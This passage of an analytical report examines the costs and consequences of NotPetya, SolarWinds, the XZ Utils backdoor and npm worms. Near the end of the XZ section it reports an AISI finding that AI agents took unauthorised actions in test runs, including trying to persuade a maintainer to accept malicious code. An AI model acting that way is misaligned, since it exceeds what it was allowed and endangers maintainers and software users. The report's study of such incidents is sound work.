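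The study converts the result into $7.3 billion of lost profit, four times the $1.8 billion of direct losses, and calls this conservative. The fourfold ratio, which the 2023 journal version keeps, is the study's best-known finding, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that customers suffered at all. The paper's averages produce $7.3 billion if customers lost 1.3 per cent of their *profits*. The measured effect was 1.3 percentage points of their *assets*, which for the same companies would be nearly $120 billion a year. That total is not credible either. The analysis weights all companies equally, but the largest quarter of the customers own about four-fifths of the assets, so an average across companies is a poor guide to the total in dollars.

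It is probably a coincidence that $7.3 billion and $1.8 billion add up to $9.1 billion, which is close to the White House figure. There is no evidence that the White House counted customers' losses.

The study also leaves out many victims, including companies in Ukraine and Russia, government agencies, hospitals and unlisted firms. It omits Saint-Gobain and the law firm DLA Piper because it lacked data on their trading partners. Gofman (2020), who discussed the paper at a Federal Reserve conference, pointed out that harm can spread through sales, credit between companies or connected computers. The study's data would therefore not distinguish a customer infected by the worm from one that only had a late delivery.

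Most customers coped by using up cash and borrowing from banks at higher interest rates, and did not cut jobs or investment. Within six months they had added 13 to 15 per cent more new suppliers in the victim's industry than similar firms had, and in 2018 they were more likely to drop the affected supplier.

### Insurers and the war exclusion

By mid-2019 PCS estimated insured losses from NotPetya at more than $3 billion, well above the $1.8 billion in the table. The gap suggests that the companies' public figures were low, although the estimate may include claims that insurers were contesting. About 85 per cent of the estimated loss fell on property policies that did not explicitly cover cyberattacks. Johansmeyer told the trade news site Artemis that Merck alone accounted for more than half of the total.

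Merck's 26 property policies together covered up to $1.75 billion of losses above the first $150 million. They covered "all risks", expressly including corrupted data and software, but excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents. Most of the insurers refused to pay, citing this exclusion. Many later settled, and eight were still disputing $699 million when the case reached the appeal court.

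The insurers argued that "hostile" covers any government action that shows ill will. In May 2023 the appeal judges rejected this, holding that the exclusion required military action and did not apply to an attack on a supplier of accounting software and its civilian customers. Courts in New Jersey read exclusions narrowly, and the judges found no case in which a similar exclusion had applied outside a war or concerted military action. An earlier court had applied a war exclusion to veterans' claims over Agent Orange, a herbicide the US military used in Vietnam, but the chemical's only purpose was to wage war. The trial judge had pointed out in 2021 that insurers knew states carried out cyberattacks and had left the old wording in place.

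The ruling resolved less than its reputation suggests. The judges declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover, and neither court decided whether Russia was responsible. Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case.

Insurers had begun rewriting their policies before the appeal ruling, which K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023) describes as turning attention to new war exclusions. In 2019 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, told its underwriters to make clear whether each policy covered cyber losses, beginning with property policies in January 2020. In August 2022 it required specialist cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function. Those policies must also specify whether the exclusion extends to computers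 outside the affected country.

That last point applies almost exactly to Merck. An attack that stopped banks, payments and government offices across Ukraine would have a fair chance of meeting the new test, and a victim in New Jersey might then go unpaid, depending on which clause it had bought. The insurer would still have to show that a state was behind the attack, and the United States and Britain took nearly eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya. NotPetya probably influenced the new wording more than the Merck ruling did, because insurers had learned from the attack that one event could produce huge claims under policies that weren't priced for it.

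### The CrowdStrike outage: similar damage with no attacker

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed procedures. The outage is a useful benchmark for how much damage a bad update can do without malice.

The loss estimates are again far apart. Parametrix, a company that models cyber risk, put the loss at $5.4 billion for the largest US companies alone. A rival, Cyence, gave a best guess of $1.7 billion and a range of $1 billion to $3 billion. Johansmeyer, in *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, prefers Cyence's figure, partly because the higher one would make the outage costlier than WannaCry, a worm that spread a month before NotPetya. This is a weak argument, since the WannaCry estimate also comes from Cyence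 and there is no obvious reason the outage could not have cost more. A better reason he gives is that insurers told him total losses were not far above insured losses.

Even the lower estimates of the CrowdStrike outage's cost are of the same order as the roughly $3 billion supported by losses at NotPetya's known victims. The GRU group behind NotPetya had spent months inside M.E.Doc and used an attack tool developed by an American intelligence agency, whereas the CrowdStrike outage came from a programming mistake in an update that the company withdrew in under 80 minutes. In both cases, most of the cost arose because organisations could not work without their computers.

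NotPetya did far more damage per machine than CrowdStrike's faulty update. Parametrix's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses from the update, spread over 8.5 million computers, comes to about $640 each, while Maersk lost about $6,000 for each of its 49,000 computers. The comparison is crude because Parametrix left out smaller and foreign companies, but the difference is large and has a plausible explanation. CrowdStrike's update left files intact, and technicians could usually revive a computer by deleting one faulty file, whereas Maersk had to rebuild its network. The update also could not spread beyond CrowdStrike's customers, but NotPetya spread by itself from one office to the whole of a company and destroyed the backups that would have made recovery quick.

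The attackers' intentions still mattered, because they could have used the same access quietly. For ten weeks before 27 June, the altered M.E.Doc software had given them a way into companies across Ukraine without disrupting those companies' work. If they had kept using it only to spy, as the intruders behind the SolarWinds attack did in 2020, Maersk's terminals would have stayed open and Merck would have had no claim to make.

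## SolarWinds, 2020: thousands exposed, far fewer spied on

Orion, made by the Texas company SolarWinds, monitors and manages the machines on a network, and so tends to have broad access to them. In 2020 Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, hid a backdoor in Orion's updates. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded it, and the spies then broke into about a hundred organisations. Nothing stopped working, and more than eight months passed between the first tainted update and the public discovery.

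### How the update reached customers

The intruders were inside SolarWinds' network by January 2019. According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the company never established how they got in, but it suspected an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing or a deceptive message to an employee. The intruders studied SolarWinds' systems for about nine months and tested in October 2019 whether they could slip code into Orion. In February 2020 they began inserting the backdoor, which investigators later named SUNBURST.

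The attackers planted a program in SolarWinds' build pipeline that added SUNBURST to Orion during assembly. They didn't change the stored source code, so a programmer checking it would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds then released the compromised software as a genuine update.

Customers could download the tainted versions from late March to early June 2020. According to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), SUNBURST lay dormant for about two weeks after installation, then gathered information about the customer's systems and tried to contact a server that the intruders controlled. The intruders used this information to choose which customers to pursue, and sent them more malicious software. They also used legitimate accounts and credentials to stay in these networks for months.

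GAO describes the chosen customers as having high intelligence value. Many of the companies were technology firms whose own products could be used for further intrusions, so the SVR may have targeted some of them more to reach their customers than to steal their secrets.

Spying on only some of the exposed customers also helped the SVR avoid detection. Spying on a network takes staff time and leaves traces that a defender may notice. The security company FireEye uncovered the campaign after finding intruders in its own network, where they had stolen about 300 of its security tools. If the SVR had spied on all 18,000 customers, one of them would probably have discovered the campaign much sooner.

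### From 33,000 customers to about 100

On 14 December 2020 SolarWinds gave its first figures to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Krebs on Security (2020) reported that about 33,000 of the company's more than 300,000 customers used Orion, and fewer than 18,000 might have installed a version containing the malicious code. SolarWinds notified all 33,000, according to Security Affairs' *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted*.

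SolarWinds explained in May 2021 that the 18,000 figure came from download records. It included customers who never installed the update and others who installed it on a server without internet access, where SUNBURST could not reach its controllers. The company told investors in its annual report that it could not count installations because Orion runs on customers' own machines. The figure is therefore an upper limit on exposure. SolarWinds complained that news reports had used it as the number of customers hacked.

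Estimates of how many organisations the intruders had actually pursued changed several times. Initial reports put the number at more than 250, according to SecurityWeek. On 5 January 2021 the investigating agencies said they had found signs of follow-on activity at fewer than ten US government agencies (CISA, *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)*, 2021). Six weeks later Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, put the total at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, and warned that investigators might find more (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor*, 2021).

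In May SolarWinds estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST. The company used a sample of records from the domain name system (DNS), which computers consult to find a server's address, to infer how many infected machines had gone on to communicate with the intruders' command server. This is better evidence than a download count, but it is still extrapolated from a sample, and SolarWinds gave no margin of error. SolarWinds also had a reason to prefer a low number because it expected lawsuits.

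SolarWinds called its estimate consistent with the government's, but the two covered different groups. The White House total included victims that the SVR had reached by other means, as BNN Bloomberg's *SolarWinds Says Russian Group Likely Took Data During Cyber Attack* notes. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* had already said that the agency was investigating other ways in. GAO's 2022 report did not add an independent count, because its customer figures came from SolarWinds and its count of nine agencies came from a National Security Council official.

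If the company's estimates are right, the intruders pursued roughly one in 180 of the customers that may have downloaded the update. That ratio reflects the choices of the SVR, which could also have pursued any other customer with an infected server connected to the internet.

### Missing logs and unknown losses

After the discovery, CISA required civilian agencies to report whether they had enough records to work out what had happened in their cloud systems over the previous 180 days. GAO collected answers from 23 large agencies. Eleven had enough records, six did not and one could not say. The other five gave no answer or said the question did not apply to them.

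Even 180 days of logs, counted back from CISA's emergency order of 13 December 2020, would have reached only to mid-June, when the tainted updates were no longer available. An agency that installed one in April and kept six months of logs would have had no record of SUNBURST's first contact with its command servers, or of anything the intruders did that spring. Officials told GAO that some agencies kept logs for only 90 days and others kept none.

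Five of the 23 agencies reported unusual activity on their networks, although the White House had counted nine compromised agencies. GAO does not explain the difference. Some of the nine may not have been among the 23, which excluded the Defense Department, and others may have lacked the records that would have shown an intruder.

Without good logs, victims had to assume the worst. Neuberger said that any files or emails on a compromised network were likely to be compromised. Her statement described what the spies could reach, not what they opened. SolarWinds also could not determine exactly what it had lost. It found that the intruders had created and moved files that it believed held source code for Orion and other products, but it could not confirm the files' contents.

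Even complete logs would not have shown what the information was worth. Its value depends on what Russian officials learned from it and how they used it, perhaps years later in a negotiation or in the search for an informant. US officials who worked this out would have good reason not to publish it, since Moscow could learn from their assessment which documents mattered most. Replacement cost cannot serve as a substitute measure, because the owner of a copied document still has the original.

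At the February briefing, a reporter asked Neuberger how much the intrusion had cost. She said it had cost money and harmed national security, and that the government was still working out the extent of both. The government does not appear to have published a total since.

### The $90 million estimate

The best-known estimate, $90 million, covers only insured losses. It was made in January 2021 by Bitsight, which rates companies' security, and Kovrr, which models cyber risk. Bitsight's *The Financial Impact of SolarWinds Breach* says the figure includes investigation and response costs at affected companies with cyber insurance. It also allows for possible regulatory fines and public relations costs, according to the National Law Review's *SolarWinds Insured Losses Estimated at $90 Million* (2021).

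Insured losses from NotPetya were more than 30 times as high. Much of that difference is real, but some of it comes from which victims were insured. Federal agencies typically don't buy cyber insurance, as Bloomberg Law's *Insurers’ Bill for SolarWinds Hack Estimated at Just $90 Million* (2021) notes, so the most sensitive intrusions added little or nothing to the total. The estimate also came five weeks before Neuberger gave her count of victims, but Bitsight and Kovrr did not expect more victims to change it significantly, according to CRN's *SolarWinds Hack Could Cost Cyber Insurance Firms $90 Million*.

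The total cost of the clean-up was higher than the insured portion, but nobody seems to have calculated it. CISA ordered agencies to disconnect or switch off affected copies of Orion, and then to rebuild systems and reset accounts before using it again. At least 18 of the 23 agencies carried out forensic examinations. In June 2021, six months after the discovery, CISA was still helping some agencies remove the intruders.

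Customers that the SVR did not spy on also had costs, because they had to investigate to find that out. If 18,000 customers had each spent $10,000 on an investigation, perhaps two weeks of a specialist's time, the total would have been $180 million, twice the insured estimate. The $10,000 is only an illustration, but the example shows how a large exposure can be expensive even when very few of those exposed lose any data.

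These sums do not measure the intelligence loss. Samit Shah of Bitsight told CRN that SolarWinds was "a devastating cyber attack from a national security perspective" but not a catastrophe for insurers. Bitsight and Kovrr defined a catastrophe as an event costing more than $200 million. Both judgements can be true because successful spying leaves the victim with little to claim on insurance.

### Spying or an attack

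In their January statement the investigating agencies called the operation "an intelligence gathering effort". President Trump had played down its seriousness and suggested that China might be responsible (Defense One, 2021). Kutler (2021), by contrast, wrote in *At Pandemic Year's End, a Severe Cyber Strike* that it may have been the "cyber Pearl Harbor" that a US defence secretary had warned of in 2012.

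Whether the intrusion is called spying or an attack matters because governments generally accept that others will spy on them, and do the same in return, but expect to punish an attack. The evidence suggests that the SVR was spying. It chose targets for their intelligence value, and no public evidence has emerged that it destroyed anything on their networks, though in February 2021 Neuberger had not yet ruled out that data had been deleted or altered.

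People who judged the operation more gravely mostly worried about what it could have become. Neuberger called it "more than an isolated case of espionage" because of its scale and because access to so many technology companies could be used for disruption. GAO also concluded that the intruders could have carried out far more destructive operations. NotPetya had shown three years earlier that this fear was realistic.

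The best reason given here for treating the SolarWinds operation as more than ordinary spying is how the SVR delivered the backdoor. Reading one ministry's email does not require compromising the networks of thousands of unrelated organisations, all of which then had to treat their systems as suspect. Neuberger called this delivery "broad and indiscriminate", while the company emphasised how targeted the later intrusions were. The potential for destruction is a weaker reason on its own, because almost any spy deep inside a network could also do damage there.

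The legal definition of a "major incident" made the case look smaller in official records. US agencies must tell Congress about any incident that meets it, which broadly means one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy or the public, or a breach of the personal data of at least 100,000 people. Only five of 24 major agencies reported SolarWinds as one. SC Magazine's *Statutory restrictions hindered federal response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange* took this as a sign that statutory language can hide how serious an incident is. This is plausible, because the harm from a stolen email is hard to demonstrate. But the 19 agencies that did not report it are a poor measure of how much the definition hid. The White House found only nine compromised agencies, so at least 15 of the 24 probably had no compromise to report.

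The United States responded more firmly than is usual for spying. In April 2021 the government formally blamed the SVR, and President Biden signed an order declaring a national emergency over harmful Russian activities, including hacking, and authorising sanctions. The order covered much besides SolarWinds, so it does not show how seriously he took this one operation.

### Executive Order 14028 and what remains of it

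The main lasting effect was Executive Order 14028, which Biden signed on 12 May 2021 to improve federal cybersecurity. The evidence that SolarWinds led to the order is unusually good. Three months earlier, Neuberger had told reporters that an executive action was coming, probably with about eight measures, to close gaps found in the review of the incident. GAO says more cautiously that the intrusion prompted the order "in part".

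The order made the software bill of materials (SBOM) a familiar idea in government. An SBOM lists the components in a program, which helps a buyer quickly find out whether any of them has a known problem. It would have been little use against SUNBURST, because the intruders added their code to Orion itself while SolarWinds was building it, and the company would not have known to list that code.

Other parts of the order were better suited to the SolarWinds case. In August 2021 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set four levels of log-keeping and gave agencies deadlines for reaching the highest. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a framework for developing software securely. In 2022 and 2023 OMB told agencies to obtain signed statements (attestations) that their suppliers followed NIST's guidance, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds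 Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) explains. SolarWinds itself began building its software in three separate environments with different credentials and comparing the results, so that an intruder would have to tamper with all three.

The order also required the Department of Homeland Security to set up a Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major incidents, beginning with SolarWinds. A year after the discovery, the department had not done so. The board started work in 2022, but it first examined a flaw in Log4j, a widely used software component. The department dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

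The rules for suppliers lasted only a little longer. In January 2025 Biden ordered officials to write the attestations into federal purchasing rules, but the Trump administration withdrew that instruction, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). On 23 January 2026 OMB's director, Russell Vought, cancelled the attestation requirement itself. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), he called it "unproven and burdensome" and said it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security.

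| Requirement or guidance | Position after January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Supplier attestations | Optional; each agency decides |
| SBOMs | Optional; an agency may require one by contract |
| Inventory of software and hardware | Compulsory for agencies |
| OMB's log-keeping levels | Unaffected by the January memorandum |
| NIST's secure development framework | Available as guidance |

OMB cancelled two memoranda in January 2026 but not the order itself, and agencies kept some duties of their own. Tim Mackey of the software security company Black Duck had told Security Magazine in 2025 that the order was "practically rescinded", which is a fair description of its demands on suppliers but too strong for the order as a whole. Work on SBOMs has also continued, with CISA publishing new guidance in 2026 on what they should contain, including for AI software, according to GRC Report's *CISA Updates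 Software Bill of Materials Guidance to Expand Supply Chain Transparency*.

Lipner wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that SAFECode, the software industry group he directs, had not found the attestations especially burdensome and was mainly concerned that they covered only some of NIST's practices. He argued that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the framework anyway. If so, the requirement mattered most for companies without such a programme, which are also the least likely to follow voluntary guidance.

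### The SEC's case against SolarWinds

In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that some in the industry feared the case would discourage security chiefs from writing down weaknesses they found, since a regulator could later use the documents against them.

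In July 2024 the judge threw out most of the claims but let a narrow fraud claim over certain security disclosures continue, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). A year later the two sides told the court they had agreed to settle. Instead, the SEC dropped the case outright on 20 November 2025, and the defendants gave up any claim to their legal fees, according to Freshfields' *SEC Seeks Dismissal of Cybersecurity Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds*.

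The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) attributes the decision only to "the exercise of its discretion" and adds that the decision does not necessarily reflect the SEC's position on any other case. The SEC cannot bring the same claims again, so no court will decide in this case whether SolarWinds misled its investors.

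## The XZ Utils backdoor, 2024: judging harm that was averted

XZ Utils is a free set of file-compression tools included in nearly every Linux system. In February 2024 one of its two maintainers released a version containing a backdoor that could have let its owner into servers around the world. A programmer investigating slow logins found the backdoor less than five weeks later, before it reached the stable releases that most servers run. Nobody has found evidence that anyone used it, whereas the SolarWinds spies had months to choose among that company's exposed customers. The importance of the XZ backdoor therefore depends mostly on harm that did not happen.

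### How a stranger became a maintainer

Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils since 2009 as what he called an "unpaid hobby project". On 29 October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless change, and useful ones followed. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) records that from April 2022, messages signed Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand the project over. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and that Jia Tan might take a bigger role. Many of the email addresses used in this campaign appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, so the complainers were probably invented to push Collin into sharing control.

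By the end of December 2022, fourteen months after the first contribution, Jia Tan could change the code directly. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) found that documentation and translations made up most of Jia Tan's work, which built credibility without attracting much scrutiny. Jia Tan also published releases, answered users' questions and moved the project to a GitHub account that Jia Tan had set up. Only eight of the changes were malicious, all made in 2024.

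Most of the malicious code sat in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was only in the package that Jia Tan prepared for each release, so someone reading the public code would not have seen it. The code targeted sshd, the program administrators use to log in to a server remotely. This program does not need XZ, but Debian, Fedora and some other versions of Linux modify it to work with systemd, which starts and stops a computer's services. Systemd used XZ's compression library, and through this indirect dependency, whoever held a particular secret key could have run commands on a server without logging in.

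Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that logins on a development version of Debian were using too much processing power. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reports that a rejected login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also seen odd errors from a memory-checking tool. He first suspected tampering with Debian's copy of XZ, then found the malicious code in the project's own releases. He alerted Debian on 28 March 2024 and the public the next day.

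### What the backdoor reached

A Linux distribution, such as Debian or Fedora, combines thousands of components into an operating system. New versions of a component usually go to volunteers and developers first, and reach the stable release months or years later. Rolling distributions instead send updates to all their users continuously.

| Distribution | When it carried a backdoored version in 2024 |
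|---|---|
| Debian unstable | 26 February to 28 March |
| Debian testing | 5 to 28 March |
| openSUSE Tumbleweed and MicroOS (rolling) | 7 to 28 March |
| Fedora Rawhide (development) | Until 29 March |
| Fedora 40 (pre-release) | Some builds in March, through its testing channel |

*Debian Security Advisory DSA-5649-1* (Bonaccorso, 2024) gives a longer period, listing compromised packages from 1 February, more than three weeks before the first backdoored release. Collin's account, *xz backdoor* (2024), names only versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, so Debian may have included the earlier test packages as a precaution.

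The advisories also differ on Fedora 40. Red Hat (2024), the company that sponsors Fedora, believed the malicious code had not taken effect there, while Fedora Magazine's *CVE-2024-3094* (2024) told users to treat pre-release systems as potentially compromised. Whether a system was exposed seems to depend on the build. According to a reply beneath the Fedora article, one build was safe by accident because its packagers had switched off a feature that the backdoor needed.

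The backdoor could not work on every distribution that shipped the package. CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz* lists Arch Linux among the distributions that supplied it, but Arch does not make the change that connected sshd to XZ. No stable version of Debian, Red Hat Enterprise Linux or SUSE Linux Enterprise is known to have shipped the backdoor, and CERT-EU, the EU institutions' security response team, listed Ubuntu among the distributions that reported being unaffected.

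None of these advisories gives the number of machines that installed the package, and none can rule out a break-in. Meissner (2024), in *openSUSE addresses supply chain attack against xz compression library*, warned that it was unknown whether anyone had exploited the backdoor and that a user probably could not detect a breach on the affected machine. He recommended a fresh installation for anyone whose login server was reachable from the internet. Kaspersky's *Malicious code discovered in Linux distributions* (2024) reports no detected exploitation, but given Meissner's warning this is weak evidence that none occurred. Jia Tan's behaviour is stronger evidence. On 28 March, Jia Tan was still asking Ubuntu to adopt the new version, and breaking into a developer's test machine before Ubuntu did so would have risked the whole operation for little gain.

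The known harm was mostly lost time. Debian stopped building packages while it rebuilt its own machines, Collin had to check nearly three years of changes, and cautious users reinstalled their systems. Some copies of the backdoor also survived the clean-up. It's FOSS reported that the security company Binarly found it more than 15 months later in 12 official Debian container images, which are ready-made systems that programmers download and run.

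### How much harm was averted

The number of packages that used XZ Utils is among the least useful measures of the backdoor's reach, though it is the most dramatic. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites nearly 30,000 such packages in Debian and Ubuntu and calls the incident one of the most severe in the history of Linux distributions. But the known backdoor targeted only one program, sshd, and only on computers with a common type of processor and particular system software. A photo editor that depended on XZ would count toward the 30,000 without giving the intruder another way in. The relevant number is how many servers would have run an affected sshd that the intruder could reach, and nobody appears to have published a careful estimate.

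That number depends on which stable releases would have included the backdoor. Przymus and Durieux think Jia Tan was aiming at Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.4, due at the end of April 2024. This is doubtful, because an update within a major version normally keeps the older, tested version of a component like XZ. Fedora Magazine describes a more plausible route through Fedora 40, the starting point for the next major version of Red Hat's system. If the backdoor had been discovered two or three months later, it would have entered builds of that system and of several related ones, including Amazon Linux.

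Even that route was closing by the time Freund discovered the backdoor. On 5 March, more than three weeks earlier, systemd's developers had accepted a change that stopped it from automatically loading XZ's library, which would apparently have defeated the attack. Red Hat's next major version did not reach customers until 2025, and by then it would probably have included the change. Ubuntu's long-term release, due in April 2024, was an earlier target, which may explain Jia Tan's request of 28 March. The worst case was serious, but even if Freund had not noticed the delay, it would have required Ubuntu to accept a late update or Jia Tan to find another way from XZ into the login program.

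As a maintainer of XZ, Jia Tan could add new code at any time, and had already sabotaged a separate security feature for reasons that remain unclear. Collin had also proposed listing Jia Tan as a maintainer of the compression code in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. An estimate of the averted harm based only on the backdoor that Freund found would leave out whatever Jia Tan might have done with several more years of trust.

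The chance of discovery is just as uncertain. Freund found the backdoor in less than five weeks, and users of Red Hat's development systems had seen memory errors from 4 March, which suggests that a backdoor this clumsy would not have lasted long. But Jia Tan had explained away the errors and released a version that fixed them. Logins were still slow, but most people would not investigate a half-second delay. A stable release would have had many more users, though fewer of them would have been measuring its performance.

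An example with invented figures shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose the intruder starts breaking into servers after three months. The backdoor has a 12.5 per cent chance of surviving that long if the chance of discovery is one in two each month, and a 73 per cent chance if it is one in ten.

| Assumption | Lower case | Higher case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving three months | 12.5% | 73% |
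| Servers exposed by then | 1 million | 10 million |
| Servers the intruder would enter | 100 | 1 million |
| Average number entered, allowing for discovery | 12.5 | 730,000 |

The two results differ by a factor of more than 58,000. The chance of discovery accounts for a factor of about six, and the intruder's plans account for a factor of 10,000. In the lower result, the number of exposed servers hardly matters because the intruder wants only a hundred particular targets and has no use for a million others.

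The backdoor's design suggests a selective operation, although Kaspersky thought that a backdoor in stable distributions would probably have led to "vast numbers of server hacks". Only the holder of the secret key could use it, so other criminals could not have exploited it once they learned of it. Breaking into a million servers would also have exposed the backdoor within days, after more than two years of preparation. This looks more like preparation for long-term spying, as in the SolarWinds case, than for mass theft. But nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, and the key's holder could have used the same access to cause destruction on the scale of NotPetya.

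### Whether a near miss should count

Under the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, a near miss is something that might have harmed data or services but never did, whether because a defence stopped it or because it simply failed to happen. The definition covers both good defence and good luck. *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026) separates cases by whether a person or a system stopped the attack, and whether they did so by acting or by failing to act. The safe Fedora build worked by accident. Freund acted, but his case also involved a lot of luck, because he was not employed to watch for intruders and might have been testing something else that month.

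One objection to ranking XZ highly is that almost any near miss looks severe when judged by its worst-case reach. Popular components have serious flaws all the time, and a writer can make any of them look catastrophic by assuming that nobody would have found it and that an attacker would have used it everywhere. On this view, XZ belongs far below NotPetya, which stopped work at ports and hospitals. Counting imagined losses alongside actual ones would also reward writers for making bolder assumptions.

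One objection to scoring XZ as zero is that it rewards luck. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that organisations fail to learn from near misses because they treat them as successes and feel safer afterwards. Later research by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin, summarised in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur went on to make riskier decisions. Investors may react similarly. Van Steen and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which investors valued companies more highly after a near miss with ransomware than when there had been no attack.

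Both arguments can be accepted if averted harm stays out of the loss total. The XZ backdoor did little actual harm, and any estimate of what it might have done should state its assumptions and give a range. It is more useful to ask which defences worked and whether they would work again. The project's own review failed to catch the backdoor, as did the checks of several distributions. Slow release schedules helped, because they kept the compromised package off most servers while Freund was investigating. *That Was Close! Reward Reporting of Cybersecurity "Near Misses"* (Bair, Bellovin and colleagues, 2018) proposes a reporting system, modelled on aviation's, that would collect this kind of evidence without waiting for a damaging attack.

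### What changed for maintainers and reviewers

The XZ Utils project was stronger after the backdoor. Przymus and Durieux found that it was more active in 2025 than before Jia Tan arrived, and that it had a long-standing contributor as second maintainer. They also describe several other projects trying to reduce their dependencies, perhaps in response. They include systemd, but it made its most relevant change before the backdoor was discovered, so the discovery cannot have prompted that change.

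Linux distributions changed their attitudes more than their practices. For *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions*, Vu, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven maintainers from five distributions, and all seven called the attack a turning point. Yet all of them opposed checking contributors' identities, which they thought would conflict with their communities' norms and might not work. Most also doubted that scanning packages for malware was worth the effort. They preferred reproducible builds, in which different people independently build the same program and compare the results, but that work had begun long before the XZ attack. Reproducible builds would not have been enough to catch this backdoor, because everyone who started from Jia Tan's release package could have reproduced it. Several maintainers therefore also wanted packages built from source code that people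 could easily inspect.

The doubts about scanning were reasonable. Vu and colleagues tested Malcontent, a scanner updated to recognise the XZ attack, on 30 older examples of malicious code. It flagged 16 of them (53%), but also 934 of 1,856 projects assumed to be harmless (50%), so it barely distinguished between the two groups. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) notes that programmers also wrote new tools after the attack, including one that helps check whether a distribution's package matches its original source. The existence of these tools does not show that distributions routinely use them.

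Human reviewers still have no dependable way to recognise bad intent. Hamer, Morrison and colleagues (2026) report in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* that staff from six US government agencies met in July 2025 and discussed how a deliberate flaw can pass for an ordinary mistake. Przymus and Durieux had also warned that AI could make false credibility easier to build. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, including an attempt to persuade an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found no resulting real-world harm.

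The case for a lasting effect is weakest on funding. Przymus and Durieux mention a greater focus on paying for critical projects but give no sums, and nobody seems to have published a total for the money maintainers received because of XZ. Money would have addressed only part of Collin's problem. He was short of time and in poor health, and he needed a colleague he could trust, which Jia Tan pretended to be.

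## Self-spreading worms in the npm registry, 2025–2026

The worms that have hit npm since September 2025 steal developers' publishing credentials and use them to infect everything else those developers publish. Jia Tan, by contrast, spent more than two years earning the right to publish XZ Utils. The worms have infected hundreds of components at a time, and news reports have measured their reach in billions of downloads. The traced losses are much smaller than those figures suggest, and the largest came from one company's leaked keys.

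### How stolen publishing rights carry a worm

npm calls its components packages. A developer who maintains one holds a credential for publishing new versions of it, and the same credential may cover dozens of others. Until July 2026, npm's default settings also let any package run a script on the user's machine during installation.

An outbreak starts when somebody installs an infected version of a package, whose script steals any credentials it can find. If any of those credentials can be used to publish to npm, the worm looks up every package that the account controls. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the worm of August 2026 then downloaded each package, added its own files, raised the version number and published the result as the newest release. The original code still worked, so users had little reason to notice. Some of those users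 had packages of their own, and the worm spread through those in the same way.

Most people who install a package cannot publish packages to npm, so the worm can still steal their secrets but cannot spread further through npm from their machines. The Morris worm also exploited existing trust, but it could attack neighbouring machines directly, whereas an npm worm needs someone to install an infected package.

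### From Shai-Hulud to Tensorlake

GitHub, the code-hosting company that owns npm, learned of the first worm, Shai-Hulud, on 14 September 2025. GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages, according to its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). But SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* gives 195 packages with over 500 malicious versions, so GitHub probably counted versions. GitHub also claimed that the worm could have caused "an endless stream of attacks" without quick action, which is plausible but, like any estimate of averted harm, hard to test.

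A second version appeared in November 2025 that ran earlier in the installation and could read secrets from a build machine's memory. It also posted the data it stole in more than 25,000 public repositories (stores of a project's code and its history) on GitHub, where other criminals could find it.

In May 2026 a variant called Mini Shai-Hulud hit projects including TanStack, a popular set of website-building tools. The worm's full source code appeared on GitHub on 12 May, according to Antipov's *Опубликованы подробности последствий крупнейшей в 2026 году атаки на открытый код* (2026). The people who released it claimed links to the criminal group TeamPCP and invited others to adapt the code, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*.

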